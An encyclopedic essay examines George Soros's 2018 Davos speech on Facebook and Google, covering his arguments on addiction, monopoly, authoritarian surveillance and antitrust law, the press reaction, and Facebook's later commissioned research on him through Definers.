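# George Soros's 2018 Davos speech on Facebook and Google

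## Soros, Davos and the criticism of internet platforms before the speech

On 25 January 2018 the investor and philanthropist George Soros gave a speech at a dinner in Davos, the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum gathers business leaders, politicians and journalists each January. He spent a good part of it on Facebook and Google, which he said had become monopolies and were harming their users and democracy. He predicted that regulation and taxation would end their dominance. The speech angered Facebook's executives, and the research they commissioned on Soros became news ten months later.

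Soros, a Hungarian Jew who survived the Nazi occupation of Budapest as a teenager, studied at the London School of Economics and made his fortune running a hedge fund in New York. In 1992 the fund earned about $1 billion by betting against the British pound. Much of his money has since gone to the Open Society Foundations, a grant-making network that grew out of his work in Hungary and the rest of the Soviet bloc in the 1980s. At Davos he regularly hosted a dinner where he spoke about the state of the world. The 2018 dinner took place at the Hotel Seehof before an audience of tycoons, ministers and journalists, according to WIRED's *Scandals. Backstabbing. Resignations. Reboots. Record Profits. Time Bombs* (2019). Technology companies were a new target for him. Fortune (2017) reported that his subject at the previous year's dinner was Donald Trump. In *Elliot Schrage on Definers* (2018),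 Schrage, who was Facebook's communications chief at the time of the speech, wrote that the company had never heard such criticism from Soros before.

The foundations take their name from an idea of the philosopher Karl Popper, who taught at the London School of Economics when Soros was a student there. An open society, as Soros uses the term, has accountable government, individual freedom and open criticism. He bases his argument for it on what he calls fallibility. People who take part in events never fully understand them, so a society needs ways to find and correct its own mistakes. He uses "reflexivity" to describe how beliefs and facts affect each other. People act on their faulty view of a situation and change the situation by acting, as when investors who expect a share to rise buy it and push up the price. Soros (2018), in *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum*, mentioned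 both ideas once, near the end, without explaining them, but they help in understanding the speech. If a society corrects itself through people who notice things and argue about them, a company that steers what two billion people notice can influence that correction. This is probably why Soros, whose foundations had worked for decades on accountable government, took an interest in firms that sell advertising.

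### How the platforms earn their money

Facebook and Google are platform companies, which run online services that connect users, content suppliers and advertisers. Most of these services are free to users, and the revenue comes from advertisers, who pay to show messages to chosen people.

Facebook's News Feed is a stream of posts that software selects and orders for each user, with ads between the posts. The longer a user scrolls, the more ads Facebook can show and the more it records of what the user reads, likes and shares. Advertisers can use that record to choose their audience more precisely, which makes each ad worth more to them. *Zucked* (McNamee, 2019) describes Connect, a product the company launched in late 2008 that let people log in to other websites with their Facebook password and let Facebook track them there.

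Roger McNamee, who wrote that book, is a technology investor who put money into Facebook early and later turned against it. A month after the Davos speech, he told the PBS documentary series Frontline, in *Roger McNamee*, that under an advertising model the users are the product and the advertisers are the customers. Newspapers and television had always sold audiences to advertisers too, and so had the same incentive to hold attention. But McNamee argued that a television network showed everyone the same programme, whereas Facebook could run a separate channel for each of its two billion users and adjust it to whatever kept that person engaged. He believed that fear and anger did this best. The incentive is clear from the business model, but whether it produces addiction, and in how many people, is an empirical question.

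An argument about captured attention fits Google's search engine rather badly, although Soros treats Google and Facebook as one. Google's main product in these years was the search ad, which responds to what a person has just typed, often because that person wants to buy something. Google can earn money from a search that lasts ten seconds. The argument fits YouTube, which Google owns, much better. YouTube is closer to Facebook because its ads sit in and around videos, so more viewing means more ads.

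Both companies also benefit from a network effect, meaning that a service becomes more useful to each user as more people join it. Among ten members of a social network there are 45 pairs who could contact each other, and among a hundred there are 4,950 (for *n* members, *n*(*n* − 1)/2). Most of those pairs will never communicate, so the formula exaggerates the gain, but it shows why growth leads to more growth. New users join the network their friends already use, and a better-designed rival with few members has little to offer them. Advertisers and publishers then go where the users are. Facebook passed 100 million users in the third quarter of 2008 and a billion in September 2012, by McNamee's figures. Search has a weaker version of the effect. One person's use of Google doesn't directly improve another's searches, but more searches give the company more data for refining its results,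 and a bigger audience draws more advertisers.

### What critics were already saying

Some criticism of the platforms was already several years old by 2018. In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser gave a talk on what he called filter bubbles, arguing that Facebook and Google had begun to show people mainly what they already agreed with. Two years later Tristan Harris, a Google employee, made a slide deck about how products exploit psychological weaknesses to hook their users. The deck circulated inside the company, and Time later called it famous but noted that its message went unheeded at first. The US presidential election of November 2016 led people to take the message more seriously.

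Just after the 2016 election, Facebook's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it was crazy to think that false stories on the site had swayed the result. On 6 September 2017 the company began to disclose what it had found. Its chief security officer, Alex Stamos (2017), reported that some 470 fake accounts and pages, probably run from Russia, had spent about $100,000 on roughly 3,000 ads between June 2015 and May 2017. Most of the ads did not mention the election or a candidate, but focused on divisive subjects such as race, immigration and gun rights. About a quarter were aimed at particular places, and more of those ran in 2015 than in 2016.

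The ads were a small part of the Russian activity on Facebook. At the end of October, PBS (2017) reported that Facebook was preparing to tell the Senate about more than 80,000 ordinary posts, which might have reached 126 million people. They came from 120 pages set up by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian group based in St. Petersburg. Senator Mark Warner called the ads the tip of a very large iceberg at one of the hearings, according to remarks published by his office (2017). Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, said in written testimony that the posts made up one in 23,000 on the site, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Facebook says 126 million Americans may have seen Russia-linked political posts* (2017).

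Both numbers can be right, and neither measures how many votes changed. The 126 million is an estimate of people who may have had at least one such post in their feed over a long period, and a person can scroll past a post without reading it. The disclosures did establish that a foreign organisation had used Facebook's free tools, as well as its paid ones, to reach a very large audience for two years before the company told the public. That was damaging, given Zuckerberg's initial response.

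Late in 2017, Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive who had worked on expanding its user base, told an audience at Stanford that he regretted how social media was "ripping apart society". In *I bet on Facebook*, an article on the website of the Open Markets Institute, a Washington think tank opposed to monopolies, McNamee described the episode as decisive. He thought Facebook could previously have said that it had not caused the Russian interference and would protect its users in future. Palihapitiya's remarks made it harder for Facebook to present itself as the victim of an outside attack, because an insider had attributed the harm to the product's design, with or without Russian interference.

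The complaint about market power developed separately, mostly in Brussels. On 27 June 2017 the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law, fined Google €2.42 billion. The Commission found that Google dominated internet search and had abused that position by placing its own price-comparison service prominently in the results while pushing rival services far down the page. EU law allows a company to be dominant but not to use its dominance to shut out competitors. The fine was the largest the Commission had imposed on a single company for such conduct, and it made the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, the best-known regulator in the industry. Google appealed. The case concerned shopping results, not attention, elections or addiction, so it was a precedent for only one part of Soros's argument. It did prove that a public authority could investigate one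 of these companies for most of a decade and impose a penalty.

By January 2018 the companies had begun to concede some of the criticism. Zuckerberg announced that his personal project for the year would be to fix Facebook. On 22 January, three days before Soros's dinner, Samidh Chakrabarti, Facebook's product manager for civic engagement, wrote on the company's blog that social media could at its worst spread misinformation and corrode democracy, and that he could not promise the good would outweigh the bad. The next day in Davos, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, called for governments to regulate social media as they regulate tobacco. Britain's prime minister, Theresa May, demanded in her Davos speech on the 25th that technology companies do more against child abuse, slavery and extremist material on their services. *'A Web of Totalitarian Control'*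 (Bach 2018) reported Soros as one of several people making such demands that week. Facebook's executives had been holding a series of tense meetings at their pavilion across town, in a room that WIRED compared to a bunker.

### McNamee and the drafting of the speech

According to McNamee, Soros had help with the text. McNamee had advised Zuckerberg from 2006 to 2009, urged him to turn down a billion-dollar offer from Yahoo, and recommended Sheryl Sandberg, who became Facebook's chief operating officer. His firm, Elevation Partners, invested $210 million in the company in 2009 and 2010, according to The New Yorker's *Big Tech’s Big Defector* (2019).

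McNamee's doubts began early in 2016, when he saw misogynistic images of Hillary Clinton spreading through Facebook groups that claimed to support her rival Bernie Sanders. News then broke that a group had used Facebook's tools to collect data on people interested in Black Lives Matter and had sold it to police departments. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in June, he began to suspect that Facebook favoured angry campaigns over calm ones. Ten days before the US election, he sent Zuckerberg and Sandberg a memo. They referred him to a senior colleague, Dan Rose, who told him that Facebook was a platform, not a media company, and so was not responsible for what third parties did on it. McNamee concedes that he had no data then, only an investor's instinct that the cases were connected.

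McNamee told VentureBeat that he did not understand "brain hacking", or deliberately building habits that can turn into addictions, until he met Tristan Harris in April 2017. The two went to Washington to raise the alarm, as McNamee recalled in Tech Policy Press' *Roger McNamee Reflects on the Movement to Hold Tech Accountable*. Before the autumn hearings, he put together a course for lawmakers that he jokingly called "Internet Platforms 101". In January 2018, *Washington Monthly* published his long essay on Facebook, which Quartz summarised as a list of eight steps, several of them for regulators. He wanted to ban bots that pose as people, stop the platforms from making acquisitions, give users ownership of their personal data, and return to the older, stricter American approach to monopoly.

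*Zucked* is the main source for what McNamee did for Soros. In passages quoted in Axios' *"Zucked" book takes aim at Facebook* (2019), McNamee wrote that he spent two days with Soros, working on the speech and preparing him for questions from the press. The speech was "already great when I first saw it", he wrote, but Soros wanted it better, and they edited it line by line for more than four hours. According to the headline on the Open Markets Institute's website, McNamee helped Soros "write the speech", but by his own account he helped improve an existing draft.

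Even the smaller claim rests on McNamee's word. In the published text, Soros thanked no one for help. McNamee also had a book to sell, *Zucked*, and a reputation for placing himself near the centre of events. Facebook responded to the book by pointing out that he had not been involved with the company for a decade. One of its executives, Andrew Bosworth, had already asked on Twitter, with an expletive, who McNamee was. But Soros let McNamee reprint the whole speech as an appendix to *Zucked*, which seems unlikely if McNamee had invented his part in it. McNamee also still owned Facebook shares when he wrote the book, so damaging the company was not an obvious way for him to make money.

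The content of the speech also fits McNamee's story. In the Frontline interview, McNamee complained that publishers had to reach their readers through Facebook and Google on the companies' terms, and that American antitrust law ignored economic power as long as consumer prices did not rise. Soros had made both points at Davos. But the interview came a month after the speech, and opponents of monopoly in Washington had been making the antitrust argument well before either man, so the resemblance does not establish which lines are McNamee's. The passages on Europe, China and the open society sound distinctly like Soros.

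McNamee does not mention Harris in the lines Axios quoted about the editing, so those lines give no evidence that Harris worked on Soros's text. There is good evidence, though, that Harris taught McNamee the argument about addiction nine months before the dinner.

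## What Soros argued on 25 January 2018

Soros told his guests that his speech, planned for half an hour, would take closer to an hour. He began with the risk of nuclear war over North Korea, touched on climate change, and called the Trump administration a danger to the world that would disappear in 2020 or sooner. He then turned to the platform companies, which take up roughly a third of the published text, before discussing the European Union's troubles and, briefly, China. Early in the speech he said that humanity's power over nature kept growing while its ability to govern itself was at a low ebb. He made a similar complaint about the platforms, which he thought had grown faster than anyone's ability to control them.

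### Profiting from the social environment

Soros said that social media companies exploit the social environment as mining and oil companies exploit the physical environment. He found this especially nefarious because the companies influence how people think and behave without their noticing, which he said damages democracy and elections. An economist would call the damage an externality, a harm to people outside the transaction. A mine can poison a river for villagers who never bought its copper, and a feed that spreads false political stories can harm voters who have never opened Facebook. The comparison is weaker for Facebook's users because they signed up, while the villagers never agreed to the mine. How well it applies to users depends largely on whether they are really choosing what they do on the site.

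Soros attributed the companies' growth to rising marginal returns. Most businesses eventually gain less from each further unit of effort, but with a network effect, each new member can be worth more than the one before. He said Facebook and Google effectively controlled over half of all internet advertising revenue. He gave no source, but *Stand out of our Light*, a 2018 book by the Oxford researcher James Williams, put their share of the yearly growth in that revenue at 85 percent. If both numbers are right, the two companies' share of the total was still rising.

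Soros attributed the companies' exceptional profits largely to content that they neither paid for nor took responsibility for. He argued that publishers could not avoid the platforms and had to accept whatever terms the companies offered. *Stand out of our Light* gives this some support, describing Facebook's News Feed as the main source of traffic for news websites. But publishers also benefit from that traffic, because they can earn ad revenue from the readers who arrive. Soros did not estimate what the content was worth to each side, so it is hard to assess his claim that it accounted for most of the profits.

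The companies claimed that they merely distributed information. Soros replied that near-monopoly distributors are public utilities, and that governments should regulate them more strictly to preserve competition, innovation and "fair and open universal access". Public utilities, such as water and electricity suppliers, usually have to serve everyone on reasonable terms. That duty is hard to reconcile with his complaint about responsibility. Nobody blames a telephone company for what callers say, because it must connect them all. If Facebook had to carry everyone's posts on equal terms, it would have a better excuse for carrying the bad ones. A law could combine open access with some duties over content, but Soros did not say how he would balance the two.

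He also saw a new business model emerging, in which the companies sell products and services directly to users, bundle them, and use their data for discriminatory pricing, charging people different prices for the same thing according to what each will pay. Soros said that the companies thereby kept benefits they would otherwise have to share. Suppose one customer would pay up to €10 for a subscription and another up to €6, and that supplying it costs nothing. The best single price is €6, which earns €12 and leaves the first customer €4 better off. A company that knows both limits can charge €10 and €6, earning €16 and leaving neither customer better off.

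He also said that such pricing undermines the efficiency of the market, which does not follow. If the second customer would pay only €4, the most profitable single price is €10, and that customer does not buy. With separate prices, both customers get the subscription, which is more efficient. Discriminatory pricing can be unfair to customers without being inefficient. The passage also fits Amazon, which he did not mention, better than it fits Facebook.

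Soros called the companies monopolies but also said that they compete with each other. He argued that they are big enough to absorb start-ups that might become rivals, and that only the giants have the resources to enter one another's markets. Both claims can be true, because a company can dominate search or social networking and still compete with another giant for advertisers. But a monopoly is always of a particular market, and he never defined one. Two firms that together take half of a market's revenue do not have a monopoly of it in the ordinary sense. In the same passage he made his only mention of artificial intelligence (AI), saying the giants were poised to dominate the new growth areas it was opening up, such as driverless cars. At Davos a year later he gave AI far more weight, warning that it could entrench totalitarian control in China (Miller, *China's Xi Jinping 'most dangerous'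 to free societies, says George Soros*, BBC).

### When Facebook would run out of people

The most specific forecast in the speech concerns Facebook's growth. The company took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, Soros said, and half that time to reach the second billion. At this rate it would run out of people to convert in less than three years. He did not show his working, but one can reconstruct it by continuing to halve the interval:

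| Billion users | Years to add them |
|---|---|
| First | 8.5 |
| Second | 4.25 |
| Third | about 2.1 |
| Fourth | about 1.1 |

The last two rows add up to 3.2 years, slightly more than his figure, but about a year of that had probably passed by the time of the dinner. Facebook reached its first billion users in September 2012, so by his numbers it reached the second around the end of 2016. That would leave a little over two years.

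This reconstruction assumes that Facebook could reach about four billion people, a limit that Soros did not state. A higher limit makes little difference, because each billion is assumed to take half as long as the one before. Eight billion users, more than the world's population in 2018, would take 4.2 years from the second billion, and an infinite number would take 4.25. This growth is unrealistic, because two intervals are too few to establish a pattern of halving and a network normally slows down as it runs short of people who have not joined.

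Soros's arithmetic was wrong, but his broader point that this growth in users could not last still holds. A company that cannot find many new users has to earn more from its existing ones or enter countries that have blocked it. Soros did not say this explicitly, but it helps explain why he moved from growth to attention and then to China.

### Addiction, autonomy and "freedom of mind"

Soros said that social media companies deceive their users by manipulating their attention and "deliberately engineer addiction". He thought this could be very harmful, particularly for adolescents. He compared the companies to casinos, which have learned to hook gamblers until they lose even money they don't have.

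He did not explain how an app could do this, but Williams does in *Stand out of our Light*, drawing on *Hooked*, Nir Eyal's guide for designers. Williams summarises Eyal's method in four stages: a trigger, an action, a variable reward, and an investment of time or money by the user. The variable reward matters most. People repeat an action more often when the reward comes at random, which is why they keep playing slot machines. Refreshing a feed is similar because the user may or may not find something good at the top. Users give their attention in small amounts over time, so they seldom notice the total.

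This is decent evidence that some designers set out to create habits, which is part of what Soros alleged. It does not show how many people become addicted or how badly, and a strong habit can be harmless.

Soros then made the more serious charge that the companies were "inducing people to give up their autonomy". He said something "maybe irreversible" was happening to human attention that went beyond distraction and addiction. Soros did not define autonomy in the speech. In *The Citizen is the Product*, a chapter of the same book, Williams (2018) distinguishes three kinds of attention, which help separate autonomy from distraction. A person needs the "spotlight" to do the task at hand, the "starlight" to live by longer-term goals and values, and the "daylight" to reflect on which goals and values to have.

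A student who sits down to write an essay and instead watches videos all evening still knows what she meant to do and can be annoyed that she didn't do it. If this goes on for years, she may drift away from the career she wanted. At worst, she loses the habit of asking what she wants, and then she has no standard by which to object. Soros's worry seems closest to this last case, which would explain why he thought the loss might be permanent for people who grow up in the digital age. It would also explain why he connected the loss to politics, since he said that people without freedom of mind are easy to manipulate.

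Soros credited the phrase "the freedom of mind" to John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century British philosopher. The idea is Mill's, but the wording is probably a paraphrase. In the passage of *On Liberty* that Williams quotes, Mill writes of the "inward domain of consciousness" and "liberty of thought and feeling", and Williams glosses the passage as "freedom of the mind". The law professor Blasi (2024), in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?*, quotes a similar expression, "liberty of thought and discussion".

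Soros said that it takes a real effort "to assert and defend" what Mill called the freedom of mind. This wording may owe something to Williams. Extracts in *Stand Out of Our Light* show that his prize-winning essay, the starting point for the book, called on people to "assert and defend our freedom of attention" and cited Mill as a precedent. Williams describes Tristan Harris as a friend, and Harris had taught Roger McNamee, who helped to edit the speech. The phrase could have reached Soros through them, though nobody has documented this. Soros and Williams both care about Mill and smartphones, so they could also have arrived at similar words independently.

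Mill's work also supports Soros's argument less than Soros implied. Mill argued that society should not interfere with adults for their own good, and an adult who likes scrolling through Facebook for three hours could cite that principle in her defence. To answer her, Soros would have to argue that the companies have impaired her ability to choose. The argument is easier to make for adolescents, because Mill exempted children from his principle.

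The weakest step in the speech is the inference that platforms take away people's autonomy because they influence them. Newspapers, churches, friends and ordinary advertising also influence people, often without their noticing, and we don't usually conclude that they have taken away anyone's capacity to judge. To show that platforms do, one would want evidence that heavy users become worse at reflecting on their goals, or that they keep acting against goals they still hold, but Soros offered none. He asserted that the danger had "already played an important role" in the 2016 US presidential election, although Facebook's disclosures about Russian activity had not established that. Williams doesn't supply the evidence either, since he presents the three kinds of attention in his chapter as an exploratory device and says he is not making a scientific argument.

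### An alliance with authoritarian states

Soros called his next fear "even more alarming". Authoritarian states could ally themselves with the large, data-rich companies and join corporate surveillance, which he thought was still at an early stage, to their own well-developed surveillance. The result could be "a web of totalitarian control" beyond anything that Aldous Huxley or George Orwell imagined. Soros did not explain how this would work, but platforms hold records of what people read, whom they talk to and what holds their interest. With those records, the police could find critics before they organised, and the state could choose propaganda for everyone else. Such an alliance could combine the control through fear that Orwell wrote about with the control through pleasure that Huxley described.

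He expected these "unholy marriages" to happen first in Russia and China. His reasons for including China were that its technology companies were fully equal to the American ones and had the full support of Xi Jinping's government, which was strong enough to protect them at home. A company that depends on the state for protection cannot easily refuse to give it data. He said nothing about Russia's companies, and seems to have included the country because of its government, which he had earlier described as a mafia state.

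Soros argued that American companies wanted to enter these markets, which he called vast and fast-growing. China blocked Facebook and Google's search engine at the time, so its government could set conditions for entry, such as censorship or access to users' data. Soros said that the companies were "already tempted to compromise themselves" and that dictators might gladly cooperate, both to control their own people and to gain influence in the United States and elsewhere. He did not name a specific deal or negotiation.

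If China has its own companies as good as Facebook and Google and protects them from competition, it has little reason to let the American companies in. Soros did not address this difficulty, which makes an alliance between the Chinese state and a Chinese company much more plausible than one with Facebook. An American company could offer its foreign users, which is perhaps why Soros mentioned influence abroad. He was also more cautious here than elsewhere in the speech, saying that an alliance "could" come about and "may well" lead to totalitarian control.

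### Monopoly law in the United States and Europe

Soros expected Europe to act first. He said that American regulators were too weak to withstand the companies' political influence, while the European Union had no platform giants of its own. He also thought European law was better suited to the task because it protected privacy more strongly and defined monopoly power differently. He said American enforcement focused mainly on monopolies created through acquisitions, whereas EU law prohibited the abuse of monopoly power however a company gained it.

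This misdescribes the American statute. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty* (2011), forbids anyone to "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize" any part of trade, and it does not mention buying other companies. The Supreme Court set out the test in the *Grinnell* case of 1966, which the law review article *The Morality of Monopolization Law* quotes. A company breaks the law if it has monopoly power in a relevant market and has wilfully acquired or maintained that power, rather than growing through a better product, business skill or luck. "Acquired" refers to the power, so a company that never bought a rival can still be guilty. The government's case against Microsoft, which began in 1998, was mainly about how the company protected its Windows monopoly. Soros may have meant that American agencies spent most of their effort on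 mergers, which would more fairly describe what they did in the years before he spoke.

His argument was stronger for Europe. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty prohibits "any abuse" of a dominant position, however the company gained it (European Union, 2016). Several of the article's examples of abuse resemble his complaints. One is imposing unfair prices or other unfair trading conditions, which could include the terms that publishers have to accept. Another is tying unrelated obligations to a contract, which is close to bundling. A third is treating trading partners unequally in a way that puts some at a competitive disadvantage, though this example fits businesses better than ordinary consumers.

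US and European competition law have more in common than Soros suggested, because neither makes it illegal to be big. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, having a monopoly and charging high prices are both legal in America. The clearest difference is that an American monopolist may charge what it can get if it won its position fairly, while Article 102 allows the European Commission to treat an unfair price as an abuse in itself.

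Even in Europe, this power over exploitative terms has received less official guidance than the rules against shutting out competitors. On 3 September 2026 the Commission adopted its first full guidelines on exclusionary abuses, according to the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU*. It will still pursue exploitative practices and may issue guidance on them later, according to CDE Almería's *The Commission adopts EU Guidelines on abusive exclusionary conduct by dominant undertakings* (2026). The guidelines also bear on Soros's loose use of "monopoly", because they treat dominance as generally unlikely below a market share of 40 percent, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026). Soros gave only a combined share of over half, so we cannot tell from his figure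 whether either company passes that mark in advertising.

Soros criticized American law for measuring harm by a rise in the price that customers pay, which he called a "strange doctrine". He said that such harm is almost impossible to prove when most services are free, and that the doctrine ignores the valuable data the companies collect. He was describing the consumer welfare standard, which judges a company's conduct by its effect on consumers.

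That standard covers more than price. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, says that harm to consumers can include lower quality and less innovation. NetChoice has an interest in defending the standard, but this reading would make its members responsible for more kinds of harm. A court could in principle treat weaker privacy as a fall in quality. But prices are much easier to measure than privacy, so Soros had a point about how the standard works in practice.

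Soros also overlooked the prices advertisers pay, even though he had said that advertisers are social media companies' true customers. If Facebook or Google used its power to overcharge them, an American court could find harm in those prices without putting a value on a free search or a user's data.

### "A menace", and the prediction

Just before comparing American and European law, Soros said that the internet monopolies have neither the will nor the inclination to protect society from the consequences of their actions, and "that turns them into a menace". It was therefore up to regulators to protect society. "Menace" became the best-known word in the speech, but the published text does not contain the phrase "menace to society". BNN's *George Soros says Trump administration is danger to the world* put only "menace" in quotation marks and added "to society" outside them, which is a fair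 paraphrase but easy to mistake for a quotation. Soros may have departed from his script, since a line in Dawn's *Your days are numbered* differs slightly from the published version. Soros (2018) changed "a menace" to "a public menace" in *Threat to Society and Security*, a rewritten version for the opinion site Project Syndicate on 14 February.

Soros said it was "only a matter of time" before the global dominance of the American companies was broken. "Regulation and taxation will be their undoing", he said, and Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, would be their nemesis. He cited the Commission's case against Google as evidence. The case had taken seven years to build, but he believed that its success had greatly accelerated regulation and that Vestager was beginning to change attitudes in the United States as well.

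One successful case is weak support for such a large claim. Soros set no date and did not say what would count as the end of dominance, which could mean a break-up, a loss of users or merely tighter rules. The public-utility regulation he had asked for could improve Facebook's and Google's conduct while leaving them as dominant as before. The growth argument does not help him either, because a network with no one left to sign up is at its largest and is hardest for a rival to challenge.

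Soros gave even less support for his prediction about taxation, which he mentioned once in the speech without describing a particular tax. A competition commissioner cannot impose taxes, and EU tax laws generally need every member state's agreement. In the February version, Soros still predicted that regulation and taxation would be the companies' undoing, with Vestager leading the effort, but he left out the word "nemesis" and the line about their days being numbered.

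## How the press and the companies responded in 2018

Many of the first reports led with Facebook and Google, although Soros had also talked about nuclear war, Trump and Europe. The French news agency AFP's *Soros to Google and Facebook* (2018), whose headline continued "Your days are numbered", turned a remark about the companies into a threat addressed to them. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the Washington Post's story as *Facebook and Google are doomed, billionaire George Soros says* (2018). Fortune's *George Soros* (2018) carried a Bloomberg story with his charge of deliberately engineered addiction in the headline. The German broadcaster DW's *Soros in stark warning against US tech giants* (2018) treated the possible alliance between the companies and authoritarian states as his strongest point.

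Soros said the companies' days were numbered, which suggests that their dominance would end soon, but he gave no date. Several reports made the end sound close. The Post wrote that regulation and taxation would "soon dethrone" the companies, and Bloomberg that their dominance would "soon be broken". Business Insider wrote in *George Soros calls Facebook and Google a 'menace' to society* that greater regulation was "just around the corner".

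DW connected the speech to what journalists were calling the "techlash", the growing hostility to large American technology companies. Germany's Federal Cartel Office was then investigating whether Facebook abused its market position in how it collected data. The office's head, Andreas Mundt, said he was looking closely at the link between data and market power. The office was treating data as part of the harm, which Soros said American law could not do.

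The Post saw signs that left and right were coming together against Silicon Valley. Its main examples were a Democratic economic programme that promised stricter antitrust enforcement and Republican senator John McCain's support for a bill on disclosing who pays for online political ads. Soros was an awkward figure for such an alliance because many conservatives detested him.

The columnist Cheryl Chumley responded the day after the speech in The Washington Times (2018). She ridiculed Soros's record of predictions without mentioning Facebook or Google. A year earlier in Davos he had predicted that the stock market's rally would end, but the S&P 500 had since risen by almost 30 percent. AFP made the same point more gently and added that he had called China's growth rate unsustainable, though the growth had continued.

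This is a good reason to doubt Soros's forecasts, but not his description of the companies' business. Chumley's rule, to bet against whatever he says, didn't work very well either when she applied it to his prediction of a Democratic landslide in the 2018 elections. Democrats won the House that November, though Republicans kept the Senate.

Other commentators were more impressed. Moisés Naím, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2018), a foreign-policy think tank, counted the speech among the meeting's biggest surprises. Cohen (2018), in *Soros reminds Davos of slippery slopes*, called the annual dinner an antidote to the forum's pomp and thought Soros had partly upstaged Trump, who was about to arrive.

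The online magazine Fair Observer took the argument about attention most seriously. Its article treated monopoly as the traditional charge and the capture of attention as the worse one. It said the theme came from former insiders such as Tristan Harris and Facebook's first president, Sean Parker, and that Soros had turned it into something like a manifesto. In a satirical definition, it described attention as gradually replacing money as a means of payment. Taken literally, this would help Soros's case against American antitrust law. If users pay with attention, a free service has a price, and a company raises that price when it adds more ads to the feed.

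None of these articles tested Soros's economic argument. A free-market critic could have replied that people get services they value for free, and that heavy regulation often protects large companies because Facebook can afford many compliance lawyers and a start-up cannot. The companies' behaviour gave the second point some support. The Post reported that both had said they were open to more government oversight of their advertising. ProMarket, a publication on political economy, cited a Wall Street Journal report that some of the usually libertarian technology executives in Davos had warmed to regulation. They may have been sincere or may have wanted to look cooperative, but they did not seem to expect regulation to ruin them.

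### Facebook investigates its critic

Neither company answered Soros in public at first. Google declined to comment to the Post, and Facebook did not immediately respond to the paper. Facebook declined to comment to Business Insider, and Google did not immediately respond.

Facebook's staff privately began researching Soros's motives at once, according to a December letter from the company's general counsel, Colin Stretch. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, had been in Davos but not at the dinner. Within days she emailed senior communications and policy executives about Soros. The New York Times revealed the email on 29 November, in a story that WRAL carried as *Sheryl Sandberg Is Said to Have Asked Facebook Staff*.

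Three people who knew of this email told the Times that Sandberg had instructed her subordinates to find out why Soros had criticised the companies and whether he stood to gain financially. Facebook said only that she had asked whether he had shorted its stock (bet that the price would fall), and that the research was already under way when she asked. Nobody has published the email, so it is hard to tell which account is accurate.

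Facebook gave some of the research to Definers Public Affairs, a Republican-linked firm in Washington. Schrage, the communications chief, later said Facebook had hired Definers in 2017, along with firms close to the Democrats, to broaden its range of advisers after the election. Rival companies in technology, telecommunications and media were pressing for regulation, and the pressure grew after Facebook disclosed the Russian activity that September. Definers collected press clippings, wrote messaging documents and contacted reporters. After the Davos speech, it used public information to look into whether Soros had a financial motive.

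Definers expanded its work on Soros when a coalition called Freedom from Facebook began campaigning to break up Facebook. It researched the groups behind the coalition and gave reporters a document about them, which BuzzFeed News published in *This Document Is Some Of The Research Facebook Commissioned On George Soros* (2018). The document consisted largely of links and excerpts from news stories and blogs, under headings such as "GEORGE SOROS CONNECTION". It said that the coalition had a six-figure advertising budget, that it was unclear who was paying, and that at least four member groups "receive funding or are aligned with George Soros". BuzzFeed News called the document "largely innocuous" and somewhat incoherent, but also learned of at least one longer document.

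### The story comes out

On 14 November 2018, the New York Times published an investigation of how Facebook's leaders had handled its scandals. According to Shaban's summary in *Soros wants Facebook probed after report of a smear campaign*, the Times reported that the firm Definers had presented Soros as the "unacknowledged force" behind an apparently broad movement against Facebook. Definers had also urged reporters to look for financial connections between Facebook's critics and Soros's family or philanthropies.

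Patrick Gaspard, the president of the Open Society Foundations, wrote to Sandberg the same night. In the letter, printed in Axios' *George Soros' foundations blast Facebook as threat to democracy*, he accused Facebook of hiring the firm "to stir up animus" against Soros at her direction. He reminded her that campaigns to demonise Soros had contributed to death threats and to the delivery of a pipe bomb to his home the month before. He added that much of the antisemitic material about Soros spread through Facebook.

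Facebook quickly dropped Definers. On 15 November, Sandberg wrote that she had not known Facebook had hired the firm or what work it was doing, and she called the antisemitic conspiracy theories about Soros abhorrent. She also phoned Gaspard, who told National Public Radio that this was only a first step (WKNO, *Facebook Under Fire For Allegedly Hiring A Republican Public Relations Team*). He wanted a public apology to all the critics concerned and an independent review of what Definers had produced and circulated.

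Shortly before Thanksgiving, Schrage, who was already leaving the company, took responsibility in a memo to employees. He confirmed the research on Soros and said he had approved hiring Definers. In a comment below the memo, Sandberg corrected her earlier account. She wrote that she did not remember the firm, but that some of its work had gone into materials presented to her and a few emails she received had mentioned it. Neither mentioned that Sandberg had sent an email about Soros herself.

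That omission did a lot of damage when the email became public a week later. BuzzFeed News' *Sheryl Sandberg Emailed Staff To Conduct Research On Billionaire George Soros* (2018) reported that Facebook confirmed she had sent the email but insisted she had never directed research on Freedom from Facebook. Her statements can all be literally true, since she could have asked about short selling without knowing which firm would look for the answer. But readers of the memo would have assumed that she had nothing to do with the inquiry.

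On 4 December Gaspard published a letter to Facebook's board alleging that Sandberg "did not speak in good faith" about Definers (Stampler, 2018, *Facebook’s Board Wrote Soros’ Foundation A Letter Fully Supporting Sheryl Sandberg*). Stretch replied for the board the next day in a letter reproduced in Pulse Ghana's *Facebook's board backs COO Sheryl Sandberg* (2018). He wrote that Sandberg's question about short selling had been "entirely appropriate given her role" and that she had told Gaspard the truth. He offered no new evidence that she had, but said that she and Zuckerberg had ordered a full review of the company's work with communications consultants. Like Schrage, he quoted Soros as calling Facebook a "menace to society", which is the newspapers' wording.

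Stretch's letter also comes closest to replying to the speech itself. He listed what Facebook had done since 2016 against disinformation and hate speech, and pointed out that the Open Society Foundations and many of their grantees used the company's free services to raise money and win support. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks Facebook only harms an open society, but it doesn't answer Soros's complaint about dependence. Soros had said that publishers could not avoid the platforms, and a charity that needs to reach people may be in the same position.

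### Ordinary diligence or a smear

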